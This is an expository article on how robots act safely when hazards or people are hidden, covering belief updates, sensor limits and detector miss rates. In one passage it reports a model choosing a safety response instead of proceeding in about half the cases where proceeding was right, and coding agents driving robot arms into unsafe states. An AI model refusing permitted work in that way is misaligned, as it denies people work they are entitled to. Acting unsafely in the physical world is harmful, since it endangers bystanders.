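# Robot Safety When Hazards and People Are Hidden: When to Look, Ask or Go Ahead

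## Acting when part of the scene is hidden

Partial observability means that a robot's sensors do not reveal everything in the scene that is relevant to its decision. Nearly every task outside a fenced-off factory cell involves some of it. A camera records only surfaces, from one side, a limited number of times a second. It cannot show what is behind a kitchen counter, and water and white vinegar look the same in its images. The missing information usually makes no difference to the job, but sometimes it includes the presence of a person.

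Suppose someone tells a home robot with cameras, two arms and a wheeled base to empty an unlabeled bottle of clear liquid into a bucket, then carry a hot pan from the stove to the table. The route to the table passes a counter that hides part of the floor. Usually the bottle holds water and the floor is empty. But the bottle might hold bleach, and if there is acidic descaler in the bucket, pouring would release chlorine gas. Or a two-year-old might be sitting behind the counter. The instruction would be the same in every case, and the camera image might be too.

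Researchers have mostly studied an easier version of this problem, in which the image shows what makes an action unsafe. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, on 1,512 pairs of instructions, one safe and one unsafe. In one example, the image shows a living room with a scented candle and nearby curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is fine, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill may start a fire. On average, the models in the main comparison judged both instructions correctly for only 24.1% of pairs. They failed mostly by approving both. All of those models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, now have successors.

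Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, express this distinction in symbols. I is the instruction, K is the robot's general knowledge and O is its observation. The function h equals 1 when the information in the brackets is enough to conclude that the job is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. For an openly harmful order, h(I, K) = 1. Switching on an induction cooker is routine unless the pot on it is empty, so h(I, K) = 0, but h(I, K, O) = 1 when the robot observes that the pot is empty. In the kitchen with the unlabelled bottle, h(I, K, O) = 0 as well, so the robot can't settle what to do by reasoning about the image.

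Benchmarks tend to leave out that harder case. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,632 test decisions for robots and rejected any frame in which something hid a key object. That is sensible if the aim is a clear right answer, but a good score on such a test is little evidence of how a robot would handle a case like the counter.

### State, observation and belief

The state, written s, is everything true of the scene that matters to the task: what the bottle and the bucket hold, how hot the pan is, whether a child is behind the counter, where the robot's own arms are. The observation, o, is the data from the robot's sensors. A dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), lists three limits on the observation: it covers only the robot's surroundings, occlusion hides parts of them, and new observations arrive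 at a finite rate. Until the next one arrives, the last observation is the robot's only description of the scene.

The belief, b, is the set of probabilities the robot assigns to the possible true states of the scene, given what it has sensed so far. For household work, *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) builds the belief from objects, their attributes, their changing conditions and the relations between them.

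The standard mathematical model for choosing actions based on a belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. The table follows the notation of *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, a survey by Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022).

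| Symbol | Part | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Each combination of liquid, bucket contents, pan temperature, child or no child, robot position |
| A | Actions | Pour, carry, slow down, lean to see, ask, stop |
| Ω | Observations | "Nobody detected"; the owner's answer "it's water" |
| T(s′, a, s) | Transition model | Probability that action a turns state s into s′; covers a child who crawls out meanwhile |
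| O(o′, s′, a) | Observation model | Probability of receiving o′ when the state is now s′; covers the detector's misses |
| R(s, a) | Reward | A little for a delivered pan, a very large negative number for a burn |
| γ | Discount factor | Between 0 and 1; makes later rewards count for less |
| b₀ | Initial belief | The probabilities before the robot has sensed anything |

A task with a fixed end also has a horizon, the number of steps allowed. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief, chosen to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards. The expected immediate reward of an action is R(b, a) = Σₛ R(s, a) b(s), which weights the reward in each state by the probability of that state. A 3% chance that a child is present therefore adds 3% of the penalty for burning a child, which can still outweigh the reward for serving dinner on time.

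After each action and observation the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o′ | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ η

The sum predicts how the scene may have changed. The factor in front of it corrects the prediction using the sensor readings, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a child behind the counter at 10% and leans sideways to see round the end. *Act, Perceive, and Plan in Belief Space for Robot Localization* (2020) gives an example of spotting windows, with a 0.2 chance of missing a window that is there and a 0.1 chance of reporting one that is not. We use those error rates for the robot's look, and the other numbers here are invented.

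1. **Predict.** While the robot leans, a child who is there wanders off with probability 0.2, and one who is not there arrives with probability 0.05. The chance of a child becomes 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125.
2. **Correct.** The detector reports nobody. That happens with probability 0.2 if a child is there and 0.9 if the floor is empty. The two products are 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 and 0.875 × 0.9 = 0.7875, and 0.025 ÷ 0.8125 gives about 3.1%.

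If the detector had reported a child, the same calculation would have given only a 53% chance that one was there, because false alarms are common when the floor is mostly empty.

If the robot now turns away for as long as the lean took, the prediction step alone raises the probability from 3.1% to 7.3%. If the robot never leans and only runs its detector from the stove, "nobody detected" is equally likely whether or not a child is behind the counter, so the correction step changes nothing. *SAFARI* (2026), a system for robots that survey an area for hazards, accounts for this in its map. It records a negative observation only for a visible spot where the detector should have found a hazard of the given size. It then sorts the ground into regions with evidence of a hazard, regions with enough negative evidence, and regions where the observations are inconclusive. The floor behind the counter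 belongs in the third category, which many simpler maps lack.

An agent in a POMDP needs no special rule for gathering information. In the textbook example that Lauri and colleagues use, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure's door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door straight away loses 45 points on average. After one listen, opening the door more likely to hide the treasure still loses 6.5 on average, so listening again is better. After two answers that agree, the agent is about 97% sure and the door is worth opening. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) makes the same point for robots that must reach a goal and avoid danger on the way. A robot that is too uncertain can guarantee neither,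 so it has to look in order to do its task.

Solving a POMDP can take a lot of computation. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, recalls that roboticists long dismissed the model as impractical, until solvers that sample possible futures and accept a good answer instead of the best one made many realistic problems manageable. Vahs and colleagues observe that avoiding a collision takes fast reactions while gathering information takes planning further ahead, and that a single search handles both badly. They split the work into layers that run at different speeds. Builders who never run a solver can still use the table as a checklist. For example, if the row for the observation model is empty, somebody has usually assumed that the sensors are perfect.

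### Proceed, slow down, look, ask or decline

At any moment the robot in the kitchen has five choices. Proceeding takes no extra time, and its only drawback is the harm that follows if the hidden fact turns out badly. Some of that harm can't be undone, such as the harm from pouring out a bottle.

A robot that moves more slowly takes longer, but any collision is gentler and its sensors get more frames in which to detect a person. Lauri and colleagues describe a driverless car that slows at a junction without traffic lights to learn what the pedestrians intend, and gets through sooner overall. Moving slowly does very little to reduce the danger from the bottle, though, because bleach still gives off chlorine when it is poured gently into descaler.

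Looking covers anything the robot does to get a better observation, from turning its head to lifting an object to weigh it. It takes time and can do damage. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) lists robots that approach a person to improve the view, arms that knock into what they are trying to uncover, and cameras that collect private details the task doesn't need. In the kitchen, the order of looking and picking up the pan matters because a robot that leans round the counter with the pan already in its gripper brings the pan closer to the child.

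Asking takes someone's time and patience. It works only if someone within earshot knows the answer, and a person who thinks they know what is in a bottle may be wrong.

Declining a task leaves it undone and can be unsafe. A robot that declines to move a pan, for example, may be leaving it on a lit burner. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark on when robots should hold back, instructs models to abstain when the requested object is not visible, when the instruction fits several objects, or when it rests on a false premise. None of these conditions applies to a clear request for an unlabelled bottle in plain view, even though the robot may not know what the bottle contains.

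Published schemes rarely include all five responses. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) propose a robot that chooses between moving to a better viewpoint, inspecting an object, asking the user and doing the task. They have not built it yet, and its options don't include going slowly or declining. Cui and colleagues have six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure, and hand over to a human. They don't include looking, so a robot using this scheme can't choose to walk round the counter for a better view, even when that would be sensible.

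When choosing from that menu, current models tend to be cautious. Given single images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose to proceed in 4.6% of the cases that called for some safety response, but chose something else in 49.2% of the cases where proceeding was right. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 6.5% and 41.7%. Sun and Zhang got a very different result when GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm without a menu of responses. Neither it nor the two other models they tested declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode. On ordinary requests that the scene made dangerous, between 71% and 100% of attempts ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and its settings, and the rest were failed attempts at the same thing. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks differ and there were only 36 of them, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's answers about safety predict what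 it will do with a robot arm.

### Why the robot does not know

Which of the five is worthwhile depends a good deal on why the fact is missing. The child behind the counter is hidden by a blocked view, as was the child who came out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo car. When the view is blocked, another viewpoint or a lower speed can help.

The liquid in the bottle is visible, but no camera can show the property that matters, so walking round the bottle doesn't help. The robot needs a different sensor, a record of who filled the bottle, or someone to ask. The heat of the pan also belongs in this group if the robot has only ordinary cameras, but not if it has a thermal camera.

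A robot can also misperceive things in plain view. The child is standing beside the counter, fully lit, and the detector does not report a person. Press accounts of a worker's death at a South Korean packing plant in 2023 described a similar error, saying that a robot had mistaken the man for a box. This kind of error is harder to act on because the robot has no sign that anything is wrong. Its image is clear, so it has no reason to look again, and a second frame from the same spot may well produce the same error. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) warns that failed detections can severely impair safety in the control that depends on them, and therefore models the probability of a detection as a function of the danger's position relative to the robot.

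A guarantee against one of these does not cover the others. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes a statistical guarantee for robot navigation that holds only for objects within the robot's view. A separate planner has to handle hidden obstacles, so a builder cannot accurately claim that the guarantee covers the whole kitchen.

Better sensing alone does not make a robot's plans safe. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) asked nine language models to plan household tasks from complete written descriptions of each scene, including details such as which stove burner was hot. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, finished the task safely in 78% of cases, and none of the others reached 65%. Hidden facts did not cause the failures, because the plans ignored information the models had been given. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

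### How doubt gets lost between camera and motor

Many current robots are chains of separately trained parts. A detector marks people and objects in the image and gives each a score. A vision-language planner takes the image and the instruction and writes the next step in words. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motions, carries out that step. A low-level controller converts the motions into motor currents. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) contrasts such hierarchical systems with modular ones and with end-to-end designs, in which one network turns images directly into motions. Some robots have no separate detector. In the newest variant, which Sun and Zhang tested, a general coding agent uses the camera images to write a program that moves the arm.

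According to *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), the planner runs far less often than the motion model, and its last instruction stands until a timer runs out or a success detector fires. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that in Helix, a system from the robot maker Figure, the large model runs 7 to 9 times a second and the small motion model runs 200 times a second, with a single fixed-length list of numbers passing between them. So the robot issues more than twenty motion commands each time the large model reads the scene.

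Now suppose a child's shoe sticks out from behind the counter. The detector gives "person" a score of 0.4, but it reports only objects that score above its confidence threshold of 0.5, so the list it passes on contains no person. The planner reads the list and writes "carry the pan to the table". The motion model receives that sentence, which doesn't include the score, and the controller follows the resulting path precisely. A score of 0.4 need not mean a 40% probability, but it was some evidence of a person, and the planner gets the same list it would get if the floor were empty. The uncertainty about the bottle is lost in the same way when "clear liquid, probably water" becomes "pour the water".

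Passing the planner's doubt to the part that produces the motions helps only if that part acts on it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examined one hierarchical system and found that the part producing the motions made too little use of the planner's plan. Even if the planner notices the shoe and plots a detour, the robot may therefore still move in a straight line. The motion model's own confidence is not a safe substitute for the planner's doubt. Zollo and Zemel (2025) found in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by their account the first study of the question, that such models' confidence did not match how often they succeeded.

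Some designs preserve part of the uncertainty. *PEACE* (2026), a control system for drones, gives the planner a flag for each detected object that marks whether the depth reading behind its position is valid. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) still uses a threshold, typically 0.7, but when a fact that matters to the plan is uncertain, the system can observe again instead of treating the fact as false. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (2024) describes the most thorough method, which draws many possible scenes from the belief and runs the planner on each. If there is a 3% chance that a child is behind the counter, about three in a hundred sampled kitchens would have one there, and the planned route would pass too close in those three. A model that manages 7 to 9 runs a second needs more than ten seconds to get through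 a hundred kitchens one after another, so the sampling has to use a smaller, faster model or happen before the robot picks up the pan.

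## Listing what the robot's sensors cannot show

If a planner samples a hundred possible kitchens from its belief, none will have bleach in the bottle unless bleach is on the list of possible contents. The builder has to write that list before the robot runs. A blind-spot inventory is a systematic way to do this, with one row for each fact that could make an ordinary step harmful.

1. Split the task into steps, each with one contact or one movement. "Empty the bottle" becomes gripping, lifting, uncapping, pouring and putting down.
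2. For each step, write down who or what could come to harm, and how.
3. Write down the fact that decides whether the harm happens, as a question with a yes-or-no answer. "Is there acid in the bucket?" is usable, whereas "Is it safe to pour?" only restates the problem.
4. Name a sensor on this robot whose reading would differ between yes and no. If the reading would be the same either way, leave the space blank, however good the sensor is.
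5. Note the conditions in which that sensor fails, and how soon its reading goes out of date.

Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did much of this in *PREVENT* for a mobile robot in a chemistry laboratory. They chose three steps of a real workflow and listed what could go wrong at each: gloves, vials, spills or broken glass on the floor; missing or uncapped vials in a rack; and glass or liquid on a tray. The robot's laser scanner could not detect anything as small as a vial on the floor, so they added cameras and gas sensors.

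### Harm without a fault

A blank row can lead to an injury even when every part of the robot works as designed. The car industry addresses this problem in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), ISO 21448 grew out of the idea that equipment's limits can violate a safety goal even when nothing has failed.

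ISO 21448 calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. It may be a gap in the specification, such as a missing requirement to check what is in the bucket, or a technical limit, called a performance insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a car's front radar as an example, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives a detector that finds too few obstacles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an insufficiency produces hazardous behaviour only in particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. In the kitchen, the camera cannot record the floor behind the counter, which is a performance insufficiency, and a child sitting there is the triggering condition.

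The standard also sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The robot pours water into an empty bucket | The robot pours bleach into descaler |
| Unknown | A situation nobody has considered, which turns out harmless | A situation nobody has considered, in which someone gets hurt |

Listing a scenario in an inventory moves it from unknown to known, so the builder can do something about it. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard then requires an explicit evaluation of the risk in known scenarios, and statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The number of scenarios in a category doesn't measure its risk, since one scenario with a toddler and a pan of hot oil can carry more risk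 than hundreds with puddles. The standard also has no method for working out how many hazardous scenarios there are, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out, so a long inventory may still be far from complete.

### Free, occupied and unknown space

The robot's map often determines whether the floor behind the counter gets its own row. An occupancy map divides the floor, or the whole volume of the room, into cells and stores the probability that each contains something. A laser beam that passes through a cell lowers the probability, and one that stops there raises it. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025) uses these probabilities to divide space into free, occupied and unknown. Before planning a route, the method shrinks the free region by the robot's radius plus a safety margin. Exploring robots extend the map by going to the frontier,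 the boundary between free and unknown space.

Many planners then ignore the distinction between unknown and free space. *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* (2022) describes the traditional approach, which classifies cells with uncertain readings as either free or occupied and plans as if all unknown cells were free. *Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments with Sparse Bayesian Kernel-based Occupancy Mapping* (2020) states that assumption explicitly. The assumption is convenient because a planner that never enters unknown space may find no route, but it treats the floor behind the counter the same as floor the robot has just scanned.

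*An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018) calls the assumption that unknown space is empty "inherently unsafe", even for drones that replan often. The assumption works in open surroundings, where most unknown space is empty, but it works less well as clutter increases and the sensor's field of view narrows. A kitchen is cluttered, and a pan held in front of a camera narrows its view. *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles* (2017) gives the example of a drone that meets an obstacle ahead and crashes into the ceiling.

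If a robot treats unknown space as occupied, its map shows it starting inside an obstacle, because its sensors never observe the spot where it starts. The 2017 drone planner avoids this by marking a small circle around the starting position as free. A home robot needs a better check there, because a toddler could be sitting against its wheels when it starts up. For the rest of the route, *FASTER* (2020) describes a compromise in which a long-range planner treats unknown space as free and a short-range planner does not. The 2018 system always plans to stop within known free space, a rule that would also suit a robot in a kitchen.

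Free cells also go out of date. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (Hwang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot pushing a box that blocks its own laser scanner. The robot's map sets a cell's confidence to 1 when the scanner observes it and multiplies that by 0.9 at each later step without an observation. Together with training that rewarded the robot for reducing its uncertainty, this map gave up to three times the success rate of the baselines. At five steps a second, confidence falls to 0.59 after one second and 0.07 after five. If a robot looked behind the counter on its way to the stove, its confidence in those cells would be close to zero by the time it had picked up the pan.

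### What is in the bottle

Weighing and touch measure how much a container holds. *FlowVLA* (2026) describes earlier systems that estimate the mass leaving a bottle from the arm's own readings, from touch or from electrical capacitance. *PanoTac* (2026) is a touch sensor that measures the sideways pull on the fingertips as the robot lifts a bottle. Its developers used 36 demonstrations to train a robot to pour out full bottles and discard empty ones, then tested it on liquid colours and couscous that were not in the demonstrations. The robot pours whatever the bottle contains, and weight alone could not distinguish bleach from water, because bleach is only a few per cent denser and a slightly fuller bottle of water would weigh the same.

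Vibration gives a little more information. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) used two-second sounds to make sealed containers vibrate, measured the vibration at three points on each surface, and classified the liquid level from a distance. In *Artificial Tactile Perception System for Exploring Internal and External Features of Objects*, a robot grips a cup and its fingertip senses how quickly the cup's vibrations die away. That rate depends on the liquid's viscosity, surface tension and height, so a change in level could look like a change of liquid. *UltraTac* (2025) added ultrasound to a fingertip and tested it on nine containers holding air, water or oil. Those contents differ from one another far more than bleach differs from water.

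An instrument has to measure an electrical or chemical property to identify the liquid. *DropleX* (2025) uses a tablet's touchscreen to sense a liquid's electrical properties through the base of its container. It distinguished tap water, deionised water and ethanol with 95.8% accuracy, detected adulterated soda with 90.9% and classified salt concentration with 85.7%. The salt result is the most relevant here because bleach is a salt solution, but an error rate of one in seven is too high when a mistake can release chlorine.

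Spectroscopy measures the light that a liquid absorbs or gives off at each wavelength. Kritzinger, Mouthaan and colleagues (2026), in *Through the bottle authentication of red wine using near-IR fluorescence spectroscopy*, told twenty red wines apart in their intact bottles, using optics arranged to avoid the signal from the glass. Identifying a mixture also requires a library of known spectra. *Automatic Identification of Compounds in Molecular Mixtures from Liquid-Phase Infrared Spectra* (2026) treats the measured spectrum y as a weighted sum of library spectra, y ≈ Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, and finds the non-negative weights wᵢ that fit best. A large weight suggests that the compound is present. The method mostly fails when two candidates have nearly the same spectrum, and it can't assign a weight to a liquid missing from the library. Neither experiment involved a robot. Bleach, vinegar and descaler are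 hard to identify this way because they are all mostly water.

Gas sensors sample the air instead. The ones Veeramani and colleagues used respond to volatile organic compounds, such as acetone and alcohol vapour, and were right in 88% to 90% of trials. Readings from spilled or uncapped isopropanol often stayed below the alarm level of 2.5 parts per million. Cameras and gas sensors together missed no hazards in 30 runs, although a true miss rate of nearly 10% could still produce that result. This type of gas sensor is wrong for the bottle, because bleach is inorganic. A chlorine sensor would give a strong reading only after the two liquids had mixed.

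A pH probe would probably be more useful in the kitchen than any of these. Bleach is strongly alkaline, descaler is acidic and water is close to neutral, so a probe dipped into the uncapped bottle and the bucket would detect the dangerous combination of bleach and descaler. Veeramani and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory robot that used a pH meter. The probe would not detect white spirit, which can catch fire near a stove.

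### Glass and mirrors

Depth cameras measure distance by comparing two views of a scene or by projecting light and measuring its return. Glass lets much of the light through and bends or reflects the rest, so the camera may report the distance to the wall behind a tumbler, or no distance at all. Ordinary images are not reliable either. The image classifier in the chemistry laboratory was right in 92% to 96.7% of trials, and small transparent objects caused most of its errors on the floor and the tray.

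A thermal camera helps with some of this, because ordinary glass blocks most of the long-wave infrared that the camera records. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Night VLA*, placed a mirror so that one box looked like two and checked whether a robot's first predicted movement was towards the real one. The movement was towards the real box in 2 of 20 trials with a colour camera alone, 12 with a thermal camera added, and 4 with a depth camera added to both. The paper does not isolate the cause of the drop, but depth cameras are known to have trouble with mirrors because they can measure the distance to the reflection. Because glass blocks the infrared, a thermal camera also cannot measure the temperature of a pan behind a glass oven door, only that of the door.

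### How hot the pan is

Thermal cameras make robots much better at choosing objects by temperature. In another test by Yu and colleagues, a robot had to pick the hot or cold bottle of water from two that looked identical. It succeeded in 78% of 50 trials with colour and thermal cameras, and in 32% with colour alone. Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) reported in *ThermoAct* success rates of 82% with thermal sensing and 42% without on sub-tasks such as lifting a warm cup or an overheated battery.

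These robots mostly learned which object was hotter, which doesn't tell them whether an object can burn a person. Son and colleagues scaled their thermal images to the range from 20 to 35 °C, so a cup at 40 °C and a pan at 200 °C would presumably look the same. *Thermo-VLA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures heat relative to a background level taken from the top of the image, so a hot extractor hood there could make a pan look cooler than it is. Its robot averaged 86% success across four heat tasks, but only 58% when it had to distinguish iced, cool and hot coffee.

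Shiny metal is a more serious problem in a kitchen. A surface's emissivity, ε, is the fraction of heat radiation it gives off compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. The rest of what the camera receives is reflected from the surroundings. In a simplified calculation, with temperatures in kelvin, the apparent temperature follows from

T_apparent⁴ = ε T_pan⁴ + (1 − ε) T_room⁴

A polished steel pan with an emissivity of 0.1, at 200 °C in a 22 °C room, would appear to be at about 57 °C to a thermal camera that recorded the full spectrum. Real cameras record only part of it, which changes the figure somewhat, but the pan still looks far too cool. Yu and colleagues name emissivity as a limit, but they tested bottles and a buried chicken wing, not pans. A patch of matte, heat-resistant paint on the pan would help, as would a sensor in the gripper. Son and colleagues describe an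 earlier design that estimates temperature by infrared and then measures it by touch.

A robot with the right sensor can still use it poorly. In *MuseVLA*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave several models raw images from a thermal camera, microphones and radar all at once. The models picked the right object in 83% to 92% of trials but finished the task in only 24% to 33%. A version that chose one relevant sensor and overlaid its reading on the object finished 76%. It chose the sensor using the camera image and the instruction, which named the relevant property, as in "pick up the hot drink". "Carry the pan to the table" does not mention heat, so the builder should make the robot always take a thermal reading at that step.

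### Live wires, covered blades and people

A wire at mains voltage is no warmer than the room if no current is flowing, so a thermal camera cannot show that it is live. The closest robot test, again by Son and colleagues, involved heat rather than voltage. Their robot switched off a hot hair straightener in 9 of 10 trials with a thermal camera and 3 of 10 without one. In the same task the robot moved a loose wire, but it had already been told that the wire was unplugged. Electricians' non-contact testers detect the electric field around a live conductor, though metal shielding can hide the field. Until a robot has a reliable test, it should treat every cable as live.

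A knife under a tea towel appears in a camera image only as a bump. Radar at 60 GHz passes through cloth and thin cardboard, and Liu and colleagues used it to find and open whichever closed box contained something. Their robot succeeded in 87.5% of 24 trials, against 4% to 21% for models with colour cameras only. But the radar's wavelength is 5 mm, so it can detect an object under the towel without showing that it has a sharp edge. With colour and thermal cameras, Yu and colleagues' robot dug up a hot chicken wing from under half a centimetre of cat litter in 60% of trials, against 14% with colour alone. The thermal camera helped because the wing's heat had spread to the surface, so it would not reveal a knife at room temperature.

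A kitchen counter is much harder to sense through than a towel. Heat radiation does not pass through it, metal appliances block radar, and microphones help only if a child behind it makes a noise. The practical remedy is to put a sensor somewhere else, such as a camera on the far wall, but the robot still needs a detector that does not miss children.

### The inventory for the kitchen

The table applies to a robot with colour and depth cameras, a 2D laser scanner and arms that measure load. Where these sensors can't answer a question, the builder can add a sensor, change the kitchen (for example, by labelling bottles) or leave the robot to find out by looking or asking.

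| Step | Harm | Deciding fact | What the robot already has | What could help, and where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncap and pour | Chlorine gas | Does the bottle hold bleach? | Nothing; water gives the same image and nearly the same weight | pH probe, which shows that a liquid is alkaline but not what it is |
| Pour | Chlorine gas | Is there acid in the bucket? | A view of some liquid | pH probe; a reading goes out of date if someone adds descaler |
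| Pour | Fire | Is the liquid flammable? | Nothing | Vapour sensor; weak vapours can stay below the alarm level |
| Pour | Electric shock | Would a spill reach a live cable? | A view of the cable, not its voltage | Electric-field tester; shielding can hide the voltage |
| Grip the pan | Burns, or a dropped pan | How hot are the pan and handle? | Nothing | Thermal camera, which reads low on polished steel; contact sensor in the gripper |
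| Leave the stove | Fire | Is the burner still on? | Knob position, if visible | Repeated thermal readings; one reading cannot separate a lit electric ring from a cooling one |
| Carry the pan | Spilled hot food | Is there glass or a toy on the floor? | Cameras, partly blocked by the pan; a scanner that misses low objects | A camera mounted below the pan; clear glass may still escape it |
| Pass the counter | A burned child | Is anyone behind it? | Nothing until the robot rounds the end; the map should show unknown | A camera on the far side, if its detector finds the child |
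| Pass the counter | A burned child | Is anyone in plain view whom the detector has missed? | The image, but no warning that the detector is wrong | A second type of sensor that fails in different conditions |
| Put the pan down | A fire or a burned hand | Is there anything under the tablecloth? | A view of a bump, at most | Radar, which shows an object but not what it is |

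## Measuring which people a detector misses

In two rows of the kitchen inventory, the robot relies on a detector to find a child, either through a camera on the far wall or through its own cameras when the child is in plain view. Developers often report a detector's accuracy as one average over everyone in the test images. In road images nearly everyone is an upright adult, so the average can be high even if the detector does badly on a toddler sitting on the floor.

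### Scoring a detector

A person detector draws a box around each person it finds, with a score between 0 and 1. Testers drop the boxes below the confidence threshold, written τ, and compare the rest with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They measure the fit by the intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

A person usually counts as found if the detector's box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the hand-drawn box. Suppose the hand-drawn box around an adult is 180 pixels tall, and the detector's box has the same width but covers only the top 100 pixels. The IoU is 100 ÷ 180, or 0.56, and the adult counts as found. If the detector's box covers only the top 80, the IoU is 0.44 and the adult counts as missed, even though a robot could have stopped for that box just as well.

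The miss rate is the share of people really present who have no matching detection:

miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of people with a match, and FN (false negatives) is the number without one. The formula doesn't include false alarms, so a detector that drew boxes everywhere could have a miss rate near zero. To compare two groups, researchers subtract one miss rate from the other. If a detector misses 10% of adults and 15% of children, the difference is 5 percentage points, and the rate for children is 1.5 times as high.

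### The effect of the threshold

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. Five were designed for pedestrians; two were versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector; and the last was the smaller YOLOv12 after extra training on pedestrian images. The table gives each detector's overall miss rate at four thresholds.

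| Detector | τ = 0 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-S, extra training | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

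Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 adds about 10 percentage points to Cascade R-CNN's miss rate and 53 to ALFNet's. It also moves MGAN from worst of the eight detectors to third best. A score of 0.5 from one detector evidently doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another, so a miss rate is of little use without its threshold, and a builder who swaps detectors has to choose the threshold again.

The first column's threshold of 0 is unrealistic because the detector reports every box, however doubtful, and a robot that stopped for all of them might never deliver the pan. The table doesn't show how many of those boxes contain nobody. Intermediate thresholds matter more. At 0.25, for example, the child's shoe that scored 0.4 would have reached the planner.

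### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues worked out each pedestrian's posture automatically from the 17 joints marked in this data set. They classed the legs as together if both knees were within 12° of straight and the legs were roughly parallel or close, which usually means the person is standing still. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for those with an elbow bent by 90° or more. Pedestrians side-on to the camera, who are often crossing in front of the car, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than those facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than those facing away.

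Hidden joints made a bigger difference. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the miss rate was for people with a given joint hidden than for people with it visible. The threshold is again 0.25, and the figures combine left and right joints.

| Hidden joint | Average of eight detectors | YOLOv12-X |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | 23 | 34 |
| Ankle | 23 | 33 |
| Hip | 18 | 25 |
| Elbow | 13 | 16 |
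| Shoulder | 13 | 14 |
| Wrist | 11 | 16 |
| Ear | 6 | 6 |
| Eye | 4 | 4 |
| Nose | 4 | 6 |

A kitchen counter hides the ankles, knees and hips of an adult standing behind it, the worst combination in the table. For Cascade R-CNN, a hidden knee added only about 7 points.

With this many pedestrians, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the paper also reports an effect size, Cohen's h:

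h = 2 × (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. The same difference gives a larger h when the rates are near zero. A rise from 1% to 6% gives an h of 0.29, while a rise from 50% to 55% gives 0.10. The average h was about 0.55 for a hidden knee or ankle, compared with small effects of 0.16 for leg posture and 0.12 for elbows.

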